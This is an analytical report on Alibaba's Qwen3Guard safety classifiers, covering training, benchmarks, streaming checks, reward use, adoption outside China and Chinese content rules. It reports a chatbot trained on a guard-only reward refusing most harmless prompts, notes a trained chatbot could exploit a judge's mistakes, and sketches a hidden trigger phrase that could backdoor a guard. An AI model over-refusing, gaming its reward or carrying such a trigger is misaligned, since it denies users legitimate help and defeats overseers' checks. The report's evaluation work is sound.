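Alibaba built Qwen3Guard-Gen by fine-tuning its Qwen3 chat models on more than 1.19 million samples. By comparison, the first Llama Guard was trained on about 10,500 examples, and the dataset behind *WildGuard* has 92,000. Chinese makes up 26.64% of Qwen3Guard's data and English 21.9%, followed by Korean at 9.91%. About 59% of the samples are responses, and the rest are prompts.

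Safety data is scarce in most languages, so the team used Alibaba's translation model to convert its training data into 15 more. Around a hundred of the 119 supported languages still have little or no safety training data of their own. For those, the guard probably relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned.

Language models wrote many of the prompts, starting from a few examples for each type of harm. To make the prompts more varied, the researchers gave the models keywords to include, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. They also created pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" (unsafe) and "How to make a cake" (safe), so that a classifier trained on both would be less likely to flag a sentence just because it contains "make".

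Harmful responses were harder to obtain because chatbots with safety training rarely write them. The researchers generated them with base models, which lack that training, including a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's previous generation. They also collected reasoning traces from Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1. The largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 84.0 in strict mode on the team's own test of traces and answers from reasoning models, compared with 59.3 for Llama Guard 4.

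Several Qwen models voted on the labels for data that people had not labelled. Their combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. What Qwen3Guard classifies as harmful therefore depends partly on Alibaba's written policy and partly on how Alibaba's Qwen models applied it.

### How Alibaba created the controversial label

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy of whoever runs the guard. In strict mode an application counts this label as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts it as safe. ShieldLM, the Tsinghua guard from 2024, already had such a label, but Zhang and colleagues relied on human annotators, who sorted the controversial cases into seven types. Alibaba had few controversial examples and generated the labels automatically:

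1. The researchers split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. They trained two classifiers on half A, one strict and one loose, by changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both classifiers labelled half B. If they agreed, the sample got that label. If one answered "safe" and the other "unsafe", the sample became "controversial".
4. The researchers then trained another strict and loose pair on half B and used it to label half A.

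Splitting the data matters because a classifier can memorise the labels of its training examples. Strict and loose classifiers would then both reproduce those labels and rarely disagree.

The method works because the mix of training examples changes a classifier's verdicts mainly in borderline cases. In an idealised classifier, the odds that a message is unsafe depend on two ratios:

odds of unsafe = (frequency among unsafe examples / frequency among safe examples) × (number of unsafe examples / number of safe examples)

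Suppose messages of a certain kind make up 3% of the unsafe examples and 2% of the safe ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples would give such a message a 60% probability of being unsafe (odds of 1.5 to 1) and flag it. A classifier trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones would give it a 43% probability (odds of 0.75 to 1) and let it through. If the messages were 20 times as common among unsafe examples as among safe ones, the probability would only fall from 95% to 91%, so both classifiers would flag them.

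Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about which mix of training examples makes a classifier strict. They first report that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, as in the calculation above. A few lines later, they write that they trained the strict model, which tends to predict "unsafe", with extra safe examples and the loose model with extra unsafe ones. The second statement probably swaps the two mixes, but anyone reproducing the method should test both. They also don't report the exact ratios.

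After creating the labels, the team split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors. The corrections raised average F1 by half a point to about one point, depending on the mode and the task.

An automatic label of this kind is easy to produce, but it does not show why two classifiers disagree. They may disagree because reasonable policies differ, or because the message is badly written, ambiguous or mislabelled. ShieldLM's annotators had to write a strict and a loose rule for each controversial answer, which is evidence of a real policy question. Alibaba's procedure has no such check. The label also does not show whose policy would forbid the content, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3Guard may not take account of regional laws and social norms.

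### NVIDIA's earlier "needs caution" class

NVIDIA's *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) had taken a similar approach in April 2024. Its 12 annotators labeled conversations between people and a chatbot using a list of harm categories that included "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases, so that they did not have to call these cases unsafe. They used that label for 3,461 of roughly 26,000 examples.

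NVIDIA built two versions of Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard twice on 11,000 examples. The defensive version treats the "Needs Caution" label as unsafe, while the permissive version treats it as safe. These versions correspond to Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes.

The results follow a similar pattern. On NVIDIA's own test, the defensive version had an F1 of 0.85 and the permissive version 0.76. The permissive version scored higher on OpenAI's moderation test (0.77 versus 0.68) and on ToxicChat, the set of real user messages (0.68 versus 0.64).

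NVIDIA's method requires a developer to choose between versions of a model, because each version gives only two verdicts. A single Qwen3Guard model can return any of the three labels, so the developer can decide afterwards how to handle controversial messages. For example, an application could block them for children and allow them for adults. Because Qwen3Guard also returns a harm category, the application could block controversial messages about self-harm and allow those about copyright.

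### What the label adds

Zhao and colleagues tested the label's effect by training the 4-billion-parameter model with and without it. The table shows F1 scores for classifying English prompts, measured before the final cleaning of the labels. The last row shows the average across the seven tests.

| Test | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
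| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The label helps a lot when a developer knows which mode suits the policy. ToxicChat's annotators were relatively permissive, so loose mode scores almost 10 points higher there than the model without the label. NVIDIA's annotators were stricter, and strict mode gains nearly 5 points on Aegis. But choosing the wrong mode can lower the score substantially, as on Aegis, where loose mode loses almost 11 points.

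The label helps only by letting developers match the mode to their policy. A developer who used one mode for all seven tests would do slightly worse on average than with the ordinary two-label model.

The choice of mode matters much less for responses than for prompts. On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who build prompt tests disagree about whether to block a borderline prompt or let it through and trust the chatbot to answer safely. There is less room for disagreement when the chatbot's answer is available to judge.

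The choice of mode can matter even more in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode across 30 of the less common languages. A company that chose loose mode because it worked well on English prompts could miss many toxic prompts in these languages.

### Reading the headline scores

Zhao and colleagues calculate their headline averages using whichever mode did better on each test. They disclose this choice, but it favours Qwen3Guard over guards with only two labels. The next table, also for English, compares those averages with the results of using one mode throughout.

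| Guard | Prompts, average F1 | Responses, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, better mode for each test | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose mode | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.4 | 62.2 |

With a fixed mode, Qwen3Guard loses its three-point lead on prompts, and PolyGuard scores slightly higher. Qwen3Guard still leads on responses in either mode. Its 0.6-billion-parameter version averages about 85 on prompts in either mode, well above Llama Guard 3, which is 13 times as large.

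A two-label guard such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma could have had a similar advantage, because a developer can change its flagging threshold to suit each policy. A fairer comparison would let every guard adjust to each test, or would choose Qwen3Guard's mode using separate examples. The headline figure is still relevant to a company that knows its policy and can choose the right mode in advance, but it overstates how well Qwen3Guard would do if the company had to guess which mode to use.

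Other researchers have also found that Qwen3Guard does well on public tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a rival guard, reports that the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.86 on prompts and 0.84 on responses from Aegis 2.0, compared with 0.76 and 0.64 for Llama Guard 3. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard had the best overall score of the ten guards tested, but that its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones.

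### Checking an answer as the chatbot writes it

Most chatbots display an answer as they produce it. A guard that checks only complete answers may flag one after the user has already read the harmful part. The developer can hold the answer back until the check is finished, but then the user has to wait.

An application can check an answer as it is generated by repeatedly running an ordinary guard, such as Qwen3Guard-Gen, on the text so far. If it does this every 32 tokens, the guard reprocesses the earlier text each time, so a 320-token answer requires processing 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream reuses its earlier computation and processes each of the 320 tokens once.

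The streaming variant does not write a verdict. It uses the numbers inside a Qwen3 model directly. After reading each token, the model has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far. The researchers added small classification heads, extra layers that turn this list into probabilities for the labels:

x = LayerNorm(W_pre × h)

risk = softmax(W_risk × x)

category = softmax(W_cat × x)

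Here h is the hidden state, and each W is a table of weights learned in training. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The risk output gives the probabilities of safe, controversial and unsafe, and the category output gives those of the types of harm. Separate heads classify the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer. The prompt heads learn from a label at the end of the message, and the answer heads learn from a label at every token.

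This training requires a label for every token, but people had labelled only whole answers, and they often disagree about the exact word at which an answer becomes harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated that point automatically, in two checks:

1. They cut a harmful answer after a given token and had several language models finish it in different ways. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged each completed answer. The token passed this check if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial, a threshold that matched human judgements well in early trials.
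2. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, read only the text up to that token and decided whether it was already unsafe.

The first token to meet both conditions marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the same label as the whole answer, and the earlier ones count as safe.

The second check exists because the first can flag a response too early. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the answer begins "Here are some practical methods". If 18 of 20 completions go on to give instructions, the text exceeds the 85% threshold, although it contains nothing dangerous yet. The larger model can classify the words so far as harmless.

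In use, the guard flags an answer only after it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. If it classifies five tokens as safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, it flags the answer at the fifth. This rule prevents a single stray classification from stopping an answer, but it delays the flag by one token.

To test the timing of Qwen3Guard-Stream's flags, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86.0% of cases. The researchers had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the test probably left out some of the hardest cases. A flag within the right sentence may also come too late to stop the harm, because it may fall at the end. Reasoning traces were more difficult. In a separate set of 569 samples that included them, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens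 in about 66.8% of cases.

Streaming reduces accuracy somewhat because the model must classify text before it is complete. The 8-billion-parameter streaming model averages 81.1 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, again using the better mode for each test. The gap is larger for the smallest model on the multilingual RTP-LX prompts, where the average falls from 74.8 to 64.4.

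Zhao and colleagues also tested a system that responds to a flag from Qwen3Guard-Stream by deleting the latest part of the answer and having the chatbot try again, up to five times. When Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba chatbot, answered without a reasoning trace, the system raised the share of answers that another Qwen model judged safe from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

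*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with SCM and Kelp, two streaming guards from other developers. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier methods usually had only rough labels for individual tokens, and that sampling many possible endings gives more accurate ones.

### Using the guard to train a chatbot

A guard model can also help train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zhao and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen as part of the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a chatbot that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

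The training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes disguised requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt. The team discarded prompts for which all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe, because the reward would not have distinguished between the answers. This left about 13,700 samples for training with reasoning traces and 6,700 for training without them.

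The first version of the reward used only Qwen3Guard. An answer scored 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final text "safe", and 0 otherwise. Answers labelled "controversial" therefore scored 0, as in strict mode.

The second version, the hybrid reward, also used a model that scores helpfulness. Calling that score h, the reward was:

- the lower of −10 and h, if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe
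- the lower of −5 and h, if the answer was a refusal
- h in all other cases

If h is 3, an unsafe answer scores −10, a refusal scores −5, and a safe answer that engages with the user scores 3. This scoring ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, and a safe, useful answer above both.

The researchers measured the results with WildGuard and a large Qwen model instead of Qwen3Guard, because a chatbot trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts might have learned to exploit its mistakes. The table shows the percentages for answers without reasoning traces.

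| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to the Qwen judge | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

Training with the guard-only reward made the chatbot almost perfectly safe because it learned to refuse nearly everything. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the chatbot must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%.

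The hybrid reward produced far fewer refusals, even though most of the test prompts were harmful. In one example, a user asked how someone might stage a relative's fatal fall, supposedly for a thriller. The original chatbot invented a method, while the retrained one gave advice on the characters' motives and on building suspense instead.

WildGuard classified about 2% of the hybrid version's answers as unsafe, while the Qwen judge classified more than 13% as unsafe. Neither figure is conclusive, and the Qwen judge is not fully independent, because an earlier version of the same model helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) warns that a second judge similar to the first can miss the same problems. Its protocol for checking safety judges used in training includes having people label some of the answers.

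When the chatbot wrote reasoning traces, hybrid training lowered its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2, but raised its score on a test of general helpfulness from 13.7 to 16.6.

Using a guard as a reward can move its safety policy into the weights of another model. Each score reflects Alibaba's rules about what counts as harm, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that meet them. Anyone who downloads the chatbot gets that behaviour, even if they never run Qwen3Guard. Changing the chatbot's learned behaviour requires more training, whereas a company can replace a separate guard in an afternoon. Qwen also recommends the guard for filtering training data, which could have a similar effect because a chatbot cannot learn from examples the guard has removed.

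Researchers have used Qwen3Guard as a reward in other projects. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gives a model up to 1.5 points when Qwen3Guard classifies its answer to a harmful prompt as safe. For sensitive prompts, a safe answer earns up to 0.5 points, and the model gets another point if it complies instead of refusing.

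The training prompts affect how much of the policy a chatbot learns. If none of them concern copyright, for instance, the guard's copyright rules will have little effect on the rewards. Zhao and colleagues measured safety and refusals across the whole test, not by category, so their experiment does not show which parts of Alibaba's policy Qwen3-4B learned.

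## Where Chinese guard models have been adopted outside China

Among Chinese guard models, Qwen3Guard has the clearest record of use abroad. Developers outside China could get the weights from the start, because Qwen's launch announcement linked to them on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, as well as on Alibaba's ModelScope.

Companies rarely disclose which filters they run, so most evidence of adoption is indirect. The best evidence is a company offering a guard model to its own customers, because the company has to keep the model running and handle complaints about it. Support in a software tool is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the tool's makers expected some demand. Inclusion in a benchmark shows that testers see the model as a serious competitor. A research paper may build on the model without anyone but its authors using the result.

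Download counts are hard to interpret because they include automated tests and repeat downloads, and do not show which country users are in. A company could also download a model once and use it to check a billion messages.

### OVHcloud

OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, lets customers send text to open-weight models on its servers through a service called AI Endpoints. Its post *Safety first*, by Alexandre Movsessian, explains how to moderate text there with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. OVHcloud published the post on 22 January 2026, four months after the model's release.

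According to the post, OVHcloud chose Qwen3Guard because it was the most effective model in extensive testing. OVHcloud offers the versions with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both missed 20% of harmful messages (an attack success rate of 0.20). The small model wrongly flagged 6% of harmless messages and the large one 4% (false positive rates of 0.06 and 0.04).

If a customer's users sent 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, either model would catch 80 of the harmful ones. The small model would also flag 594 harmless messages, and the large one 396. Most flags would be mistakes with either model, so a customer who blocked every flagged message would annoy many ordinary users.

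These figures are hard to compare with anyone else's because OVHcloud does not describe its test messages, name the guards that Qwen3Guard beat, or explain whether a "controversial" verdict counted as catching an attack. OVHcloud advises using the large model for subtler material such as jailbreaks, but both models let the same share of attacks through. Perhaps the test contained few subtle attacks.

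OVHcloud also recommends checking each part of a conversation separately, because guards detect harm better in short texts. But a guard often needs to see the question to judge the reply.

In its post, OVHcloud warns customers that a Chinese company developed Qwen3Guard, so the model's definition of toxic content may differ from theirs, and adds that they can ignore categories they don't want. It makes a similar point about American models, which it describes as highly sensitive to hate speech and political content. OVHcloud gives no example of a message that Qwen3Guard would classify differently than a European customer would, so customers have to find such cases by testing.

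In January, OVHcloud's Qwen3Guard service was free during a beta phase. In early December 2026, OVHcloud still had a product page for the 8-billion-parameter model, with instructions for calling it. Its *AI Endpoints* catalogue also listed Qwen3Guard in late November, as the only series of safety models. The catalogue keeps listing retired models for a while, so the listing alone does not prove that the service is still running.

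The product page includes a sample program that extracts the verdict and harm category from the guard model's output. The program looks for eight category names but leaves out "Jailbreak", even though OVHcloud's post presents jailbreak detection as one of the model's unusual strengths. A developer who copied the program would see that a jailbreak attempt was unsafe, but not which category it fell under.

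### Other hosts and software tools

Featherless, another company that hosts open-weight models, offers the largest version of Qwen3Guard, according to its *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* page. Future AGI, which sells tools for testing AI applications, names Qwen3Guard as one of five families of open-weight guards that companies use in production. It recommends the model for traffic that is mostly not in English, and the smallest version as a lightweight first filter. This is a vendor's impression of the market, so it is weaker evidence of adoption than a working service.

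Mozilla.ai supports Qwen3Guard in any-guardrail, a library that lets developers use many different guards through the same commands. The library's catalogue, *Guardrails*, has 17 entries for content safety, including guards made for Polish and Korean. Two entries cover Qwen3Guard's whole-message and streaming versions.

The library uses the smallest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode by default, according to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* page, so "controversial" messages fail the check unless the developer changes the setting. A message also fails if the library cannot find a verdict in the model's output.

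Mozilla.ai ran its own tests of the guard and found a false positive rate of 0.13 on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The rate was 0.81 on OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. The page does not give the size of the model tested.

Ordinary traffic contains far fewer of these trick questions, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.81 and OVHcloud's 0.04 to 0.06. But crime novelists and nurses might ask them often, and a company with such users should test the guard on their messages before relying on either figure.

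The other important tool is vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run language models on their own servers. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* guide explains how to run all three sizes of the guard on a single NVIDIA or AMD graphics processor. The guard accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses for its models, so developers whose software already uses that format have little new code to write. A company that runs the guard on its own servers can also check its users' messages without sending them to Alibaba or any other outside firm.

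### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared guard models in June 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the only one from a Chinese developer, along with guards from Meta, Google, IBM, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Four of the guards are NVIDIA's own, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

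Each model classified the same 7,232 English prompts from three public datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts |

The main score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, so ToxicChat makes up 70% of the prompts but only a third of the score. The testers also measured each guard's speed. They did not test how well the guards classify responses, where Qwen3Guard had its clearest lead in Alibaba's own results.

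Artificial Analysis converted every verdict to "safe" or "unsafe" but does not explain how it counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. That choice could easily change the guard's rank among close competitors. In Alibaba's experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, loose mode scored 14.7 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat and 4 points lower on WildGuardTest. If the larger model behaves similarly, those two datasets alone would make its three-part average about 3.6 points higher in loose mode.

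The guards also applied different policies. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard used their developers' built-in policies, while ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which take a policy as part of the request, used one that Artificial Analysis wrote for the test. Part of any gap in the scores may therefore come from the different policies rather than from how well each guard classifies content.

None of the three datasets is designed to test political content, such as criticism of a government or disputed accounts of historical events. Chinese and Western policies seem most likely to differ on these subjects. A company could therefore choose Qwen3Guard for its good average score without knowing how it classifies a question about Taiwan.

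### Other tests by researchers

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 open guards on 79,331 samples. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%, while larger models such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. The paper treats recall as the critical measure on the grounds that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. But ranking by recall favours strict guards, since a guard that flagged everything would score 100%, and Mozilla.ai's result on OR-Bench shows that strictness can lead to false alarms.

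*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard for text, images, video and audio, and uses Qwen3Guard as a baseline. Several of the researchers work at the National University of Singapore, but the lead author is also at Tsinghua, so the paper is weak evidence of adoption abroad. Its results are more useful because they come from researchers who did not build Qwen3Guard and cover both of Qwen3Guard's modes. The table gives average F1 scores on text.

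| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 84.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 83.8 | 75.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.8 | 60.0 |

The choice of mode affects prompt scores much more than response scores, as in Alibaba's own tests. On prompts, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below WildGuard in strict mode but more than seven points above it in loose mode. The any-guardrail library defaults to strict mode, so a developer who chose Qwen3Guard for its ranking might need to change a setting to get that performance. The Llama Guard models score well below Qwen3Guard in either mode, which helps explain why developers outside China would consider a Chinese alternative.

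### Western guards built on Qwen

Some guard models developed outside China are built on Chinese general-purpose models. A largely Carnegie Mellon team made PolyGuard-Qwen by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and made another version of PolyGuard from a model by the French company Mistral. Researchers in the United States also built a version of DuoGuard on Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters.

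Qwen is an attractive base for a multilingual guard that has to check every message quickly, because it comes in small sizes and handles many languages. These qualities also made it useful to Chinese developers.

A guard model gets most of its ability to understand text from its base model and most of its safety policy from its fine-tuning data. PolyGuard-Qwen learned from its American developers' labels, so it does not inherit the harm taxonomy of Qwen3Guard, which came out later. Its Chinese base model could still influence its judgements, especially on subjects that the labels barely cover. Comparing it with the PolyGuard version built on a French base model would help test this. If the base model has much influence on political judgements, the two versions should disagree more often about political messages than about topics such as bomb-making.

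CHILLGuard's developers later drew on both projects, so Chinese researchers were building in turn on American work that had started from Alibaba's models.

### Qwen models as teachers at NVIDIA

Chinese models have had a less visible role in NVIDIA's guards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard for text and images, released on 2 June, that NVIDIA fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3. Neither the name nor the base model suggests a Chinese connection, but Qwen models did three jobs in preparing its training data:

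- A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters helped write prompts and responses, along with models from Google, Mistral and NVIDIA itself.
- The same Qwen model was one of three that labelled some of the synthetic examples. Google and Mistral made the others.
- Two newer Qwen models wrote the reasoning traces from which the guard learned to explain how a message fits a policy.

NVIDIA says it trained an earlier guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, on reasoning traces from the smaller Qwen3-32B. The correct labels came from NVIDIA's own dataset, which people and automated tools had labelled.

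Labelling gives a model more influence over policy than the other two jobs. If Qwen labels a message about a protest unsafe, the new guard learns that judgement directly. NVIDIA limited this risk by using judges from three developers and having people annotate much of the data. Reasoning traces have a less direct influence because the verdict can come from elsewhere, but a guard that imitates them may still learn which features of a message Qwen treats as relevant.

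These were general-purpose Qwen models, not Qwen3Guard. Alibaba promotes Qwen3Guard for filtering training data and providing reward signals when training chatbots, but there is no clear public example of a Western developer using it for either. Such use would be hard to detect from outside, since a filtered dataset does not list what the filter removed.

### Peking University's data abroad

Researchers outside China have also used BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two datasets of questions and answers that Peking University labelled for safety. The Allen Institute for AI used both to test how well WildGuard judges chatbot responses. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* includes BeaverTails as one of its four datasets. Zhu and colleagues trained their guard partly on BeaverTails and tested it on both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF.

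A test set has a modest influence on which safety policy developers adopt. When developers use BeaverTails to compare guards, guards score higher when they agree with Peking University's annotators. One of the annotators' rules was that an answer is safe if it removes the risk in the question, so a developer who chooses the highest-scoring guard is partly choosing one that follows this rule.

Many of the BeaverTails questions came from Anthropic, so the data is not entirely Chinese. When the Allen Institute tested WildGuard on the dataset, it was partly using American questions with Chinese labels. The licence for both collections forbids commercial use, which probably explains why they are more useful to researchers than to companies building products.

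### Little sign of YuFeng-XGuard or SingGuard

There is far less evidence of use outside China for YuFeng-XGuard, another guard from Alibaba, and SingGuard, a Chinese family that includes guards for AI agents. OVHcloud's catalogue has no series for either, and Artificial Analysis did not include them in its comparison. Zhu and colleagues used YuFeng-XGuard as a baseline, and it scored below Qwen3Guard's better mode on both tasks. Hugging Face has a SingGuard model in a format for ordinary computers, but its availability doesn't show that anyone relies on it.

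Both families are newer than Qwen3Guard and have had less time to spread. Some organizations may also be using them privately. For now, almost all the evidence of adoption outside China concerns Qwen3Guard.

### What favours adoption

Much of Qwen3Guard's appeal comes from its permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies such as OVHcloud host the model and sell access without asking Alibaba. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard is also available for commercial use, but because it builds on Gemma, users must accept Google's terms and list of prohibited uses as well as NVIDIA's licence.

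Language coverage is the other main attraction. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, compared with 12 for Nemotron 3.5 and 8 for Llama Guard 3. The practical difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, because Alibaba had little or no safety data in most of those languages. Still, a company with users in Poland or Indonesia may prefer an imperfect guard to one that doesn't officially support their language.

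Size matters because a guard adds cost and delay to every message. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and needs only modest hardware, while the smallest Llama Guard has about 1 billion. In OVHcloud's figures, the small Qwen3Guard appears to catch as many attacks as the large one but raise more false alarms.

### Security objections

The main political objection in the United States is to Chinese models in general. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI. The chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. They want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,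 and to build up American open models. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor as users.

These recommendations have not become law. A rule covering all Chinese open-weight models would presumably include guards, so a federal contractor might have to replace Qwen3Guard even if its chatbot was American. The warning about slow removal applies less to guards than to chatbots, because a guard is a separate component that returns a short label. Replacing it means adjusting the code that reads the label and testing the new guard's error rates.

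The technical risk also depends on how a company runs the guard. Its users' messages go to Alibaba if it uses Alibaba's hosted service, but not if it runs the weights itself or uses OVHcloud. The weights are a file of numbers, and a guard that can only return a label cannot send data anywhere.

A hidden trigger is harder to rule out. In principle, a developer could train a guard to classify any message containing a secret phrase as safe, and ordinary benchmarks would almost certainly miss it because none of their prompts would contain the phrase. There is no public evidence of such a trigger in Qwen3Guard, and a guard from any country could have one. A concerned company could run a second guard from another developer and block whatever either one flags, but this would produce the false alarms of both.

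Anyone writing a ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Qwen3Guard clearly does. PolyGuard-Qwen has Chinese weights that American researchers retrained, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 has American weights trained partly on Chinese models' output. A rule based on the developer's nationality would allow both, while one based on the origin of the weights would exclude PolyGuard-Qwen and still allow Nemotron 3.5.

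## Harm categories compared, from the MLCommons list to Chinese regulation

The harms a guard flags depend on its taxonomy, so a rule based on its country of origin would not sort guards by what they flag. Western developers write their own taxonomies or adopt an industry list, as Meta did with the MLCommons hazards. Companies that offer AI services to the public in China must also account for a list of harms in government standards, which supports the registration and testing of those services.

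### What Chinese law asks providers to filter

China's basic rules for online content predate today's chatbots. They come from the *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The rules apply to anyone who publishes online in China and ban eleven types of content. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as pornography, incitement to crime and violations of privacy. Others protect the state by banning content that subverts state power, damages national unity, harms the honour of the state, denies the deeds of "heroes and martyrs", undermines state religious policy, or spreads rumours that disturb the social order.

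The provisions list nine more types of content as "adverse" rather than illegal. These include misleading headlines, gossip, sexual innuendo, improper comments on disasters, and vulgar or kitsch material. Platforms must not spread illegal content and must try to keep out adverse content. A platform that finds either must act immediately, keep records and report it to the authorities. A separate article encourages people to publish material such as explanations of Xi Jinping Thought. Guard models have no equivalent category, since they only detect content to reject.

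China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extended these duties to AI. A provider counts as the producer of what its model writes, so it is responsible for illegal answers even if users asked for them. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

The measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. So Alibaba could probably publish a guard model's weights for developers abroad without following any Chinese list of harms.

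TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, turned these general duties into a checklist. TC260 is the committee responsible for China's national cybersecurity standards, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that helped draft the document. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight violations of "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of values. They are subverting state power or overthrowing the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; separatism or undermining social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; and anything else that the law prohibits.
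- Nine kinds of discrimination: by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and a category for other kinds.
- Five commercial violations, including infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets and unfair competition.
- Seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation, privacy or personal information.
- Two failures of quality in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling. One is gross inaccuracy, and the other is content too unreliable to help the user.

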